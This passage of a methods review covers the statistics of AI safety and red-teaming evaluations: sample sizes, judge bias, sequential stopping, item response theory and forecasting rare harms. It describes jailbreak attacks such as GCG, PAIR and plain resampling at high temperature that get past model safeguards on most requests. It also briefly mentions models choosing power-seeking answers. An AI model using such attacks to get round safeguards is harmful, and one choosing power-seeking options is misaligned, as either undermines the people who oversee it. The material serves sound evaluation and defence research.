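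Miller works through an example with a fixed list of 198 questions. Each model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, and the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. According to Miller, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap between the models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. In a version that ignores random variation between answers to the same question, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. Both calculations use 1/9 for the variance between questions, but Miller's assumptions give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12. With that value, the smallest detectable gap should fall from 12.9 to 6.8 points, and detecting a 3-point gap should take 727 questions. Miller's advice that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions is therefore somewhat more cautious than the example requires.

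### A published design: 384 attacks, 50 repeats

In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) explain their sample sizes, which few red-teaming papers do in any detail. They used GPT-4o to generate 384 attacks and sent each one verbatim 50 times to a target that also ran on GPT-4o, for a total of 19,200 attempts.

The number 384 comes from the textbook formula for estimating one proportion:

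n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

With the worst-case p = 0.5 and a margin of 5 points, n is 384. If each of 384 independent attacks runs once, the overall success rate will be within 5 points of the generator's true rate in 95% of studies. The formula does not cover comparisons. With two separate samples of 384 attacks and success rates near 50%, the true rates must differ by at least about 10 points for the comparison to have 80% power.

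The formula also doesn't apply to the 50 repeats. Freenor and colleagues chose that number mainly to save computation, noting that it takes 87% fewer attempts than 384 repeats of each attack would. But there was no statistical reason to consider 384 repeats. They also report that the estimates had converged by 50 repeats, but a running average always settles down in this sense, because the 51st result can move it by at most 2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error for a single attack's success rate can still be as large as 14 points.

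Many repeats made sense for Freenor and colleagues, who wanted to find pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates. They needed a separate estimate for each attack, and a margin of 14 points is good enough to find large differences. The same design would be a poor choice for a developer who wants to compare two targets. With the variances of the running example, 384 scenarios with 50 repeats would give the gap between the targets a standard error of 0.60 points. Spending the same 19,200 conversations per model on 3,840 scenarios with five repeats would cut it to 0.31. Repeating an attack word for word also leaves out the attacker's randomness, which a repeat of a simulated conversation includes.

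### Paying for judges and human raters

The sample sizes so far leave out the judge's leaning towards particular targets, which more conversations do not reduce. If that leaning has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as assumed earlier, it adds 4.5 squared points to the variance of the measured gap with one judge, and 2.25 when two judges' scores are averaged. An 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gap requires a total variance of at most 2.04 squared points, so neither design can reach 80% power with any number of scenarios.

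| Judges | Scenarios needed, with 5 repeats | Conversations per model | Verdicts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Impossible | – | – |
| 3 | 680 | 3,400 | 10,200 |
| 5 | 320 | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 230 | 1,150 | 11,500 |

A test with five judges needs fewer scenarios, fewer conversations and even fewer verdicts than one with three. These figures assume that the judges' leanings are independent, and they apply to a claim about judges in general. A developer who claims only that B scores better than A according to one named judge can go back to 180 scenarios.

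Other estimates also support adding judges early. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, Anand found that a single judge needs 153 items to be as reliable as two judges with 30. Messing projected the error of 360 possible designs for the AILuminate safety benchmark. For the same cost as the current design, using fewer items and more judges would reduce the standard error of the average rating by 9%.

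Human raters involve a similar choice. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons of two models against human ratings, using patterns of disagreement from real datasets. One dataset contains 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. For every dataset, 1,000 total ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure of performance, nearly always with more than ten ratings per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for Google Research, concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

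That conclusion depends on the measure. Extra items help more than extra raters when the score is agreement with the majority of raters, but extra raters help more when the score is how well a model matches the whole range of opinion. A developer who defines harm by majority vote should therefore spend most of a labelling budget on more transcripts. Ten or more raters per transcript make sense if the developer wants to know what share of people would consider a reply harmful. Part of the benefit of "more than ten" comes from repeating the models rather than adding people, because each model in the simulation also gave as many answers per item as there were human ratings.

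### Using a pilot

All these calculations depend on variances that the developer doesn't know in advance. Miller recommends estimating them from earlier data with many repeats per question, and sampling whole groups if the questions come in groups.

A small pilot can only roughly estimate how many scenarios a test needs. With 40 scenarios and five repeats, the estimated variance of the scenario differences would usually be between 0.6 and 1.5 times the true value, if the differences follow a bell curve. If the test actually needs 180 scenarios, the estimate from such a pilot could be anywhere from about 110 to 270. The variance estimate is even less stable when harm rates are near zero, so it is safer to plan for a higher variance than the pilot suggests.

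Separating "between" from "within" is harder, because the tester has to subtract the noise that averaging leaves in each scenario's result. Wang tested this correction with five answers to each question in a set of mathematics problems. Without it, the estimated variance between questions was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 questions, because more questions do not remove the bias. Even with the correction, the 40-scenario pilot would estimate "between" with a standard error about three-quarters as large as "between" itself. The recommended number of repeats would be little more than a guess, but the comparison of five, ten and twenty repeats showed that a wrong guess does little harm.

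The pilot's measured gap is too imprecise to use for planning. Its standard error would be 3 points, so a true gap of 4 points could easily appear as 0 or 8. The pilot's conversations can still count towards the final result, with almost no effect on the rate of false alarms, if the developer uses only the pilot's variances to plan the main test and would have run that test whatever gap the pilot showed.

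### Stopping early

Stopping the test as soon as the gap becomes significant makes a false alarm more likely. If A and B were equally safe, and the developer applied the usual threshold after each fifth of the scenarios, the chance of a false alarm at some point would be about 14%, instead of 5% with a single check at the end. More frequent checks would raise it further.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) proposes borrowing the group sequential test from clinical trials. The tester fixes the number of looks in advance and uses a stricter threshold that keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The paper uses Pocock's version, which applies the same threshold at every look, z = 2.41 for five looks.

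For the 4-point gap, Pocock's method needs up to about 220 scenarios instead of 180. The test stops after about 145 on average if the gap is real, and nearly always runs to the end if there is no gap. The O'Brien-Fleming method makes early stopping much harder, with a threshold of 4.56 at the first of five looks and 2.04 at the last, but its maximum number of scenarios is only about 3% larger than for a test without interim looks.

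Arviv and colleagues tried sequential testing on results from 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. When two models differed by more than 2 points, it usually saved at least 60% of the evaluation. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full set of questions. Their headline saving of 80% comes instead from stopping once the 95% interval for one model's score extends no more than 2.5 points either way. A tester who accepts that margin could save about as much by planning a smaller test from the start.

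Arviv and colleagues also let the tester stop when a meaningful difference has become unlikely, or when the models are shown to be within a declared margin of each other. These rules save the most conversations when two models are nearly the same, because a test that stops only at a significant gap runs longest then.

Some methods let the tester look at the data after every result, with no limit on the number of looks. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) studies confidence sequences, which are intervals recalculated as data arrive. An ordinary 95% interval is guaranteed only for a sample size fixed in advance. With a confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that every interval in the sequence contains the true value, so the tester may stop at any time and for any reason.

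One way to build such a sequence is with imaginary bets. For each possible value of the true rate, a gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value at fair odds. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The interval contains every value against which the gambler has not yet reached $20. It is usually wider than an ordinary interval from the same data because it must remain valid no matter when testing stops.

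*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) used results from 395 language models to decide which belonged in the top three on MMLU. This took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were nowhere near the top. Deciding among only the twenty highest-scoring models took 31% of their full evaluation. Similarly, a developer can quickly drop a model that is far more harmful than the rest, but should expect smaller savings when comparing models that are about equally harmful.

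Both kinds of sequential test usually assume independent observations, but five conversations from one scenario are not independent. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of how models read financial charts, handles this problem by betting on the average of each independent block of data instead of on single results. For simulated conversations, each block is a scenario. The developer should finish all the repeats of a scenario with both models before adding it to the running total. The scenarios should also run in random order, because if the medication scenarios came first, a test that stopped early would cover only medication.

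### Choosing informative scenarios

Many scenarios do little to separate models, because almost every model behaves well in them or almost every model fails. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, tries to find the ones that do. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in August 2026, applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. The chance that a model responds safely to an item is

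P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's safety, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. The information an item gives about θ is a² × P(1 − P). This is greatest when the model has an even chance of failing. For the same a, an item that a model fails 2% of the time gives about one-thirteenth as much information as one it fails half the time.

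An adaptive test updates its estimate of the model's trait level, θ, after each response, then picks the most informative remaining item. On three benchmarks, about ten items chosen this way produced model rankings that correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks, at 97–99% lower cost.

Most of that saving comes from using only ten items, however they are chosen. Ten adaptive items gave 18–34% less error than ten random ones. If error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, roughly 15 to 23 random items would have done as well as the ten adaptive ones. At 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

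A short test can rank 192 very different models well without being able to separate two similar ones. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, scores estimated from a fixed set of 25 selected items were typically off by 5.2 points, compared with 6.5 for random items. Both errors are larger than the gap between A and B.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, report savings of at least 80% on every benchmark where the short test could reach a rank correlation above 0.90. They also argue that the method separates models that all score near the top. On one benchmark, models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 differed by almost five units of θ. The θ scale stretches the difference between these scores, which makes it easier to see but adds no data. Much of the five-unit gap comes from this stretching, since the log odds of the two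 scores already differ by 3.8.

It is doubtful whether these savings carry over to simulated conversations. Both studies used fixed prompts or dialogues, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per item at temperature 0. In a simulated conversation, a scenario's difficulty also depends on the attacker, so changing the attacker could make the estimated difficulties wrong. Random variation between repeats is another problem. Wang argues that when this variation is large, no small set of questions can give a reliable signal, and cites two earlier studies in which item response theory did not work well.

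Calibration would also take 172,800 conversations if 180 scenarios were run five times on 192 targets, far more than the comparison it was supposed to shorten. The calibration describes past models. If a new model has an unusual weakness for scams, a test that stops after ten scenarios may never include a scam scenario. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their items may not stay informative for future models.

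Selecting scenarios also changes what the harm rate means. Anand built a benchmark by keeping the items on which a group of systems differed most. This spread out the systems' scores but also increased the noise, and the smallest detectable difference was 1.24 points on a 5-point scale, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for three unselected benchmarks. In a safety test, keeping the scenarios that best separate models would push the measured rates towards 50% and widen the gap between A and B in percentage points. A reader could easily mistake those rates for the rates over all scenarios.

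Weighting avoids that mistake. In the method that Hsu and Shekhar study, the tester first predicts each question's result from earlier models' records, then samples the promising questions more often. The estimate is the average prediction, corrected by the gap between the actual and predicted results on each sampled question, with each gap divided by the chance of picking that question. This keeps the estimate centred on the rate for the whole list even if the predictions are poor. But a gap on a question that was unlikely to be picked gets a very large weight, which adds noise. On some datasets, picking questions with equal probability worked better than the adaptive rules. Until someone tests adaptive selection on simulated conversations, a random sample of scenarios is the safer choice for estimating a harm rate.

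## What can be said about rare harms and repeated attempts?

Models A and B cause harm often enough that a few hundred conversations can show it. The most serious harms should be much rarer and may not appear in a test at all. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes this as a problem of scale, because an evaluation might cover thousands of examples while a deployed model might process billions of queries a day.

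### When a test finds no harm

If a target's true harm rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 300 conversations without harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is therefore about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 harmless conversations, and one in a million takes 3 million.

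The rule assumes that the conversations are independent. When the developer runs 100 scenarios five times each and finds no harm, the limit is 0.6% if the repeats are independent. If repeats of a scenario always end the same way, the test has only 100 independent results and the limit is 3%.

If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, a judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones would produce about five false flags for every correct one. There would still be few enough flags for people to read every flagged conversation.

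By the usual sample-size formula, a developer needs about 23,500 conversations per model to tell a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% with 80% power, and would expect about 24 harmful conversations from one model and 47 from the other. Kim, Gu and colleagues argue in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that differences between such low rates matter even when benchmarks show near-perfect scores. A model that is 99.9% reliable fails 100 times as often as one that is 99.999% reliable. By the rule of three, confirming 99.999% reliability would take 300,000 conversations without a failure.

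### From one attempt to many

Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

This formula applies to one scenario at a time, and putting an average harm rate into it can be badly misleading. Suppose one model causes harm 2% of the time in every scenario, and another always causes harm in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest. Both have a harm rate of 2% with one attempt per scenario. With 100 attempts per scenario, the first causes harm at least once in 87% of scenarios, while the second still causes harm in only 2%. These are the two extremes, so a model with a single-attempt rate of 2% could have a 100-attempt rate anywhere from 2% to 87%.

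More attempts per scenario can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A's 12% came from 12 scenarios in which it always caused harm, while model B had an 8% chance of harm in every scenario. B would look safer with one attempt. With two attempts, B would cause harm at least once in 15% of scenarios, and A still in 12%. With ten attempts, B's rate would be 57%.

The developer can estimate the rate for up to five attempts from the existing data. If c of a scenario's n conversations were harmful, the chance that a random K of them include at least one harmful conversation is

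1 − C(n − c, K)/C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K conversations from n. For a scenario with one harmful conversation in five, the two-attempt rate is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. Averaging this over all scenarios gives the rate for the whole test.

Real attackers may succeed more often than they would if their attempts were independent, because they learn from their failures. They may also succeed less often, for example if the provider closes their account.

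### Comparing rates that measure different things

Studies often use the same name for success rates based on one attempt and success rates based on many. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, which reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. For Generation Exploitation, the earlier researchers had sampled 392 responses to each harmful request, picked the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, and counted a success if the judge agreed that it was harmful. For GCG, they had sampled only one response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses.

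Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year survival under the old one. Enrolling more patients would not make that comparison fair. The two attack success rates also estimate different probabilities, so they do not meet the condition described earlier, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. A significance test can't detect this mismatch. If the rates of 89% and 31% each came from 100 requests, the gap would be about ten standard errors, but it would still not show which method works better. A fairer comparison would also give GCG credit for the best of 392 attempts.

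Other studies use "attack success rate" to mean the success rate of the single attack that worked best across all requests. That figure tends to be too high if the researchers used the same requests to choose the attack and to measure its success.

The earlier study also claimed that some sampling settings make models more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. On the 13B model, the single-response success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures reduced the chance of success for many requests but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero for others, which made an attacker with 49 attempts more likely to succeed at least once on those requests.

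Repeated sampling can rival sophisticated attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large study of 17 attack methods and sent them unmodified to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study. With 50 responses per request at temperature 2.0, at least one response succeeded for 83% of requests. The best attack method in the original study reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that anyone proposing a new attack should show that it beats plain resampling with the same number of attempts.

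The 83% figure does not mean that the model would give dangerous help with 83% of harmful requests. Many of the 160 requests were not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly violate the provider's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. False alarms also build up over 50 responses, as they do in Best-of-N attacks. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses would flag at least one of 50 harmless responses for 64% of requests.

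### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Making 1,000 attempts per request is expensive, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for ability tests by fitting a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success rates on individual problems. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the same idea to attacks. Their method, SABER, assumes that each request has its own fixed chance of success and that these chances follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The tester fits the two parameters to the number of successes for each request. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that succeed at least once is then approximately

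1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. If α is small, many requests have a chance of success close to zero, so the rate climbs slowly. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round.) The most accurate version of SABER starts from the measured rate after n attempts:

rate after N attempts = 1 − (1 − rate after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

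For example, the attack method ADV-LLM succeeded at least once in 100 attempts for about 63% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini, and the fitted α was 0.16. The formula predicts a rate of about 75% after 1,000 attempts, and the measured rate was 75.2%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three attack methods, two targets and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the 1,000-attempt rate with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a naive method. The naive method is easy to beat because it just returns the 100-attempt rate, treating a request that never succeeded in 100 attempts as unbreakable and one that succeeded even once as almost certain to succeed in 1,000. SABER's small average error is still impressive, but nine of its 12 predictions were too low, one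 of them by 6 points, which makes a model look safer than it is.

Repeated attempts also reversed the ranking of two targets. For the Text Augmentation attack, as scored by one of the judges, the fitted curves imply single-attempt success rates of about 5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for GPT-4.1 mini. After 1,000 attempts, the measured rates were 97.6% for Llama and 92.6% for GPT-4.1 mini. A tester who made only one attempt per request would have concluded that Llama was much safer against this attack.

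SABER can fail in several ways:

- **The Beta distribution may not fit.** It passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations of attack, target and judge.
- **Some requests may never succeed.** The basic formula always approaches 100%, although Feng and colleagues offer an extension that includes a share of unbreakable requests.
- **The request list may change.** The fitted values describe one list of requests with one attack method, target and judge.
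- **The judge may raise false alarms.** SABER would then accurately predict a success rate that is too high.

Feng and colleagues did not test the most expensive frontier models, so it is unclear how well the method works on targets that almost never comply.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show how much depends on the assumed Beta shape. They prove that, except in special cases, n attempts per task determine the success rate only for up to n attempts, no matter how many tasks the tester adds. For example, a request with a 0.01% chance of success per attempt looks almost the same after 100 attempts as one with no chance. After 10,000 attempts, the first has a 63% chance of having succeeded at least once.

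Singh and Singh also give a bound that does not assume any shape for the distribution of success rates across requests. If a share u of requests has no success in n attempts, the share with no success in N attempts is between u^(N/n) and u. In the ADV-LLM example, about 37% of requests had no success in 100 attempts, so the share with at least one success in 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 63% to more than 99.9%. The complete success counts can narrow this range, sometimes considerably.

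With 16 attempts per task on mathematics and coding tests, the highest and lowest possible failure rates at 1,000 attempts still differed by a factor of 1.5 in one case and more than 2,600 in another. On one test, a forecast based on a Beta distribution underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. The model solved one problem only 0.13% of the time and every other problem more than 20% of the time, and a smooth curve can't fit that pattern. But the remaining failure rate was about 0.2%, so the forecast of the success rate was off by only about 0.2 percentage points. The Beta forecast would be good enough to predict how many requests an attacker will succeed with, but not how many will still fail.

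### Forecasting the worst query

SABER predicts what happens when an attacker keeps trying the same requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, instead predicts how risky the worst query will be when a model receives far more queries than the test included. Jones and colleagues first estimate the probability p that each test query produces a given harmful output. This probability is informative even if the harmful output never appears in the test. They convert it to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. These points often lie close to a straight line, which Jones and colleagues extend to rarer queries.

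Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10^−5 chance of producing the harmful output and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent shrinks from 5 to 4, a factor of 0.8. A straight line implies the same factor for each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 should have a chance of 10^−3.2, or about 0.06%, and the riskiest in 100,000 a chance of 10^−2.56, or about 0.3%.

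In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues then calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the token probabilities of several Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method. 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have missed by much more. When 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

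In a smaller experiment that was closer to a real safety test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability of producing that information would exceed 50%. But this took at least a million responses, and a ten-turn simulated conversation takes far more computation than a single response.

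They also forecast how often a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose a misaligned answer, such as one that increases its own power. The average error for the worst system prompt was 5 percentage points. When no tested prompt had led the model to prefer the misaligned answer, the error was 14 points, only slightly lower than the simpler method's 18. The 14-point error is more relevant to a developer whose tests have found nothing.

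Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from thousands of test queries to billions in deployment would require forecasting over about six orders of magnitude.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when the forecast's assumptions fail. The forecast assumes that the scores keep following the straight line and that the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. If one query in a hundred million makes a model comply with a dangerous request, a test with a million queries will probably miss it, but ten billion deployment queries will include about a hundred. No formula can forecast these failures if the common queries carry no information about the rare ones.

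On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of an offensive reply for all 11 models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set. They propose training the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

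### Making rare harms easier to find

Testers can also sample from a different model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, drawing responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the target. Each harmful response gets a weight equal to its probability under the real target divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely to produce a harmful response, that response counts as one-hundredth of a harm. The average weight across all sampled responses, with harmless ones counting as zero, estimates the real target's harm rate.

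*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports a method that matches the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method could estimate probabilities of harmful responses of around 10^−4 from 500 responses, while an ordinary sample of that size would have about a 5% chance of including even one harmful response.

The method can miss harm that the unsafe version rarely produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the few samples of such harm get enormous weights, so the estimate becomes very noisy or collapses. Similarly, searching for rare triggers in the input often finds none for the rarest outputs and returns an estimate of zero, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

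In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of building an unsafe version. They periodically shift effort towards unfinished responses whose internal representations suggest they may become harmful.

These methods require the target's token probabilities or internal representations, so they are hard to use outside the company that built it. For a simulated conversation, the tester would also have to calculate the weights over every reply, and small mismatches would multiply from turn to turn. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately producing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test.

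### Which rate fits which decision?

| Decision | Quantity to estimate |
|---|---|
| Is the model safe enough for ordinary use? | Average harm rate per conversation |
| Can it withstand a persistent attacker? | Share of harmful goals achieved within K attempts |
| Could one query that works reliably spread among users? | Harm probability of the worst query |
| Will a catastrophic harm occur anywhere in the deployment? | Chance of at least one such harm across all conversations |

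For ordinary use, how the risk is spread across scenarios doesn't matter, as long as the test scenarios resemble real conversations. If a million people each have one conversation, a 2% harm rate means about 20,000 harmful conversations, whether the model fails occasionally in every scenario or always in a few. The spread matters when the same request goes to the model repeatedly. This can happen without an attacker, because AI agents may retry automatically (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference*, 2026).

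To compare two models against a persistent attacker, the developer should set K to the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make, and use the same K for both models. If that number is uncertain, reporting the rates for several values of K will show whether the ranking reverses. The developer can also report how many attempts an attacker needs to achieve a given share of goals. In one test, Feng and colleagues predicted that breaking 95% of requests would take 466 attempts, and it took 484.

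With millions of users, even a tiny harm rate can produce many incidents. A rate of one in 100,000 means about ten harmful conversations in every million, which may be tolerable for mild flattery but not for help with a weapon. For a harm that must never happen, Jones and colleagues calculate what they call the aggregate risk. If p₁ to p_n are the harm probabilities of n queries, the chance that at least one response is harmful is

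1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

If every query has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, a million queries have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a rate of about one in 20 million, and confirming such a rate by the rule of three would take about 60 million harmless conversations. Few developers could run a test that large before release, so most would have to rely on forecasts and on safeguards outside the model. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep forecasting after release, tracking the highest harm probability among real queries and using it to update the estimate of how long the deployment can continue at low risk.

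## Why do published comparisons fail to repeat?

A second laboratory that repeats a published comparison almost never gets exactly the same harm rates, because it samples new conversations and usually changes some of the setup. The comparison fails to repeat when the gap between the models disappears or reverses, which can happen even if neither laboratory made a mistake.

Published comparisons fail to repeat partly because people publish results selectively. Suppose the true gap between models A and B is only 2 points, and many developers run the paired test with 100 scenarios and five repeats. The standard error is 1.91 points, so a gap must reach 3.75 points to be significant, which happens in about 18% of these tests. If only the developers with significant results publish, the gaps they report will average 4.8 points, more than twice the true gap. Anyone who repeats a published test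 with the same design has about an 18% chance of getting another significant result.

### Small sets of requests

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) examines sources of noise at each stage of a safety test. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted it as a position paper in 2026. It mostly covers attacks on single requests rather than long simulated conversations, but tests of both kinds combine a list of requests, an attack, a target and a judge.

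Public collections of harmful requests are small, typically 100 to 500 items. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. If two models are tested on separate samples of that size, their true rates must differ by about 16 points for an 80% chance of a significant result.

Researchers often use only part of a collection, to save computation or to concentrate on harder requests. Beyer and colleagues cite papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests, and found that many researchers explain their selection poorly or not at all. With 50 requests per model, the smallest detectable gap grows to about 28 points. Without the same subset, a team can't compare a new method with the published number and has to rerun the old method. For the attack GCG, that takes 256,000 passes through the target model per request at the default settings.

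The choice of subset can also favour one model. AdvBench, a widely used collection, includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. Some developers may allow their models to answer these questions, and a subset with many of them will make those models look worse.

### Different software for the same attack

Two teams can run nominally the same attack and get different results because their software differs. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama 2 7B with 100 requests from HarmBench. Their correct version succeeded on 91% of the requests. A version that mishandled one invisible whitespace token succeeded on 63% and produced no error message.

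They then tried several reasonable versions on Llama 3.1 8B. Among other things, they changed the chat template, the standard markers and text that software puts around a user's message.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference version | 77% |
| Default chat template from a popular software library | 85% |
| Filter from a widely used version of the attack | 78% |
| Filter that allows more characters | 73% |
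| Model stored with less numerical precision | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

Removing the system prompt clearly mattered, since a 30-point fall is about 4.6 standard errors. The evidence for the other four changes is much weaker. Each version ran on only 100 requests, so each rate has a standard error of about 4 points, and none of the four differs significantly from the reference version by the simple formula. Even the 14-point gap between 71% and 85% would not be significant after correcting for all ten pairwise comparisons. A paired test might separate the versions, since they all faced the same requests, but it requires each version's result on each request.

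The paper attributes a 14-point reduction to lower numerical precision, but the two versions it compares also have different chat templates. With the same template, the reduction is 6 points.

Results also depend on the kind of attack. R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, is also fairly resistant to similar attacks but remains vulnerable to PAIR, which works differently. A ranking of models based only on attacks like GCG would probably change if they were tested with PAIR.

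Most researchers in this field generate the target's replies at temperature 0, but deployed chatbots usually sample at random. A team that repeats the test with the product's own settings therefore estimates a different harm rate. Published studies also differ in how many attempts they allow when measuring success rates, and Beyer and colleagues want researchers to state this number clearly.

### A significant result that human labels removed

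One case study by Beyer and colleagues re-examines a published comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's researchers had reported that reasoning models such as o1 complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than existing models. Beyer and colleagues tested whether the gaps were larger than chance would explain, without running the models again. They estimated the results on public data by counting pixels in a chart, and used the human labels in the original paper's appendix.

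| Measure | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to 313 harmful requests, automated judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| Safe responses to the same requests, human labels | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Harmless requests answered, out of 250 | 92.8% | 88.8% | 0.12 |

With human labels, the safety gap shrank from the automated judge's 8.6 points to 2, with a 95% interval from about −2.5 to 6.5. The loss of statistical significance is weak evidence by itself, because a small shift can move a p-value across the threshold. The stronger evidence is that the interval excludes 8.6. The judge overstated the rate of unsafe responses by 11.1 points for Claude and 4.5 points for o1, so most of the apparent gap came from its larger error on Claude. The judge in the invented example had the same problem, raising more false alarms on model A.

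Beyer and colleagues accept OpenAI's overall conclusion, because the original paper also reports results on larger internal datasets. But outsiders can't repeat those tests.

The researchers ran ten attacks on 25 models to see how common such differences are, and had two popular judges, HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's, score about 5.3 million responses. StrongREJECT's judge consistently gave lower success rates, but the difference between the judges varied by up to 25 points for particular attacks and up to 24 points across models, even among four models derived from the same original, Mistral 7B. Without human labels, the study can't show which judge was more accurate. The researchers also warn that others may be unable to reproduce this result exactly, because some runs failed for reasons that are hard to recreate.

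They recommend that anyone proposing a new attack or defence check about 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand. A check of that size would expose a bias of 20 points but could easily miss a bias of 4 points, like the one in the invented example.

### What papers disclose

Readers often can't tell from a paper whether its result is likely to repeat. Anand found 628 papers from 2024 to 2026, drew a random sample of 320, and was able to code 312. Of these, 227 compared systems using a language model as the judge. These papers cover all kinds of quality comparison, not safety tests in particular.

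| What the paper states | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Which model was the judge | 91.2% |
| How many items the test contained | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Which version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was run more than once | 19.8% |

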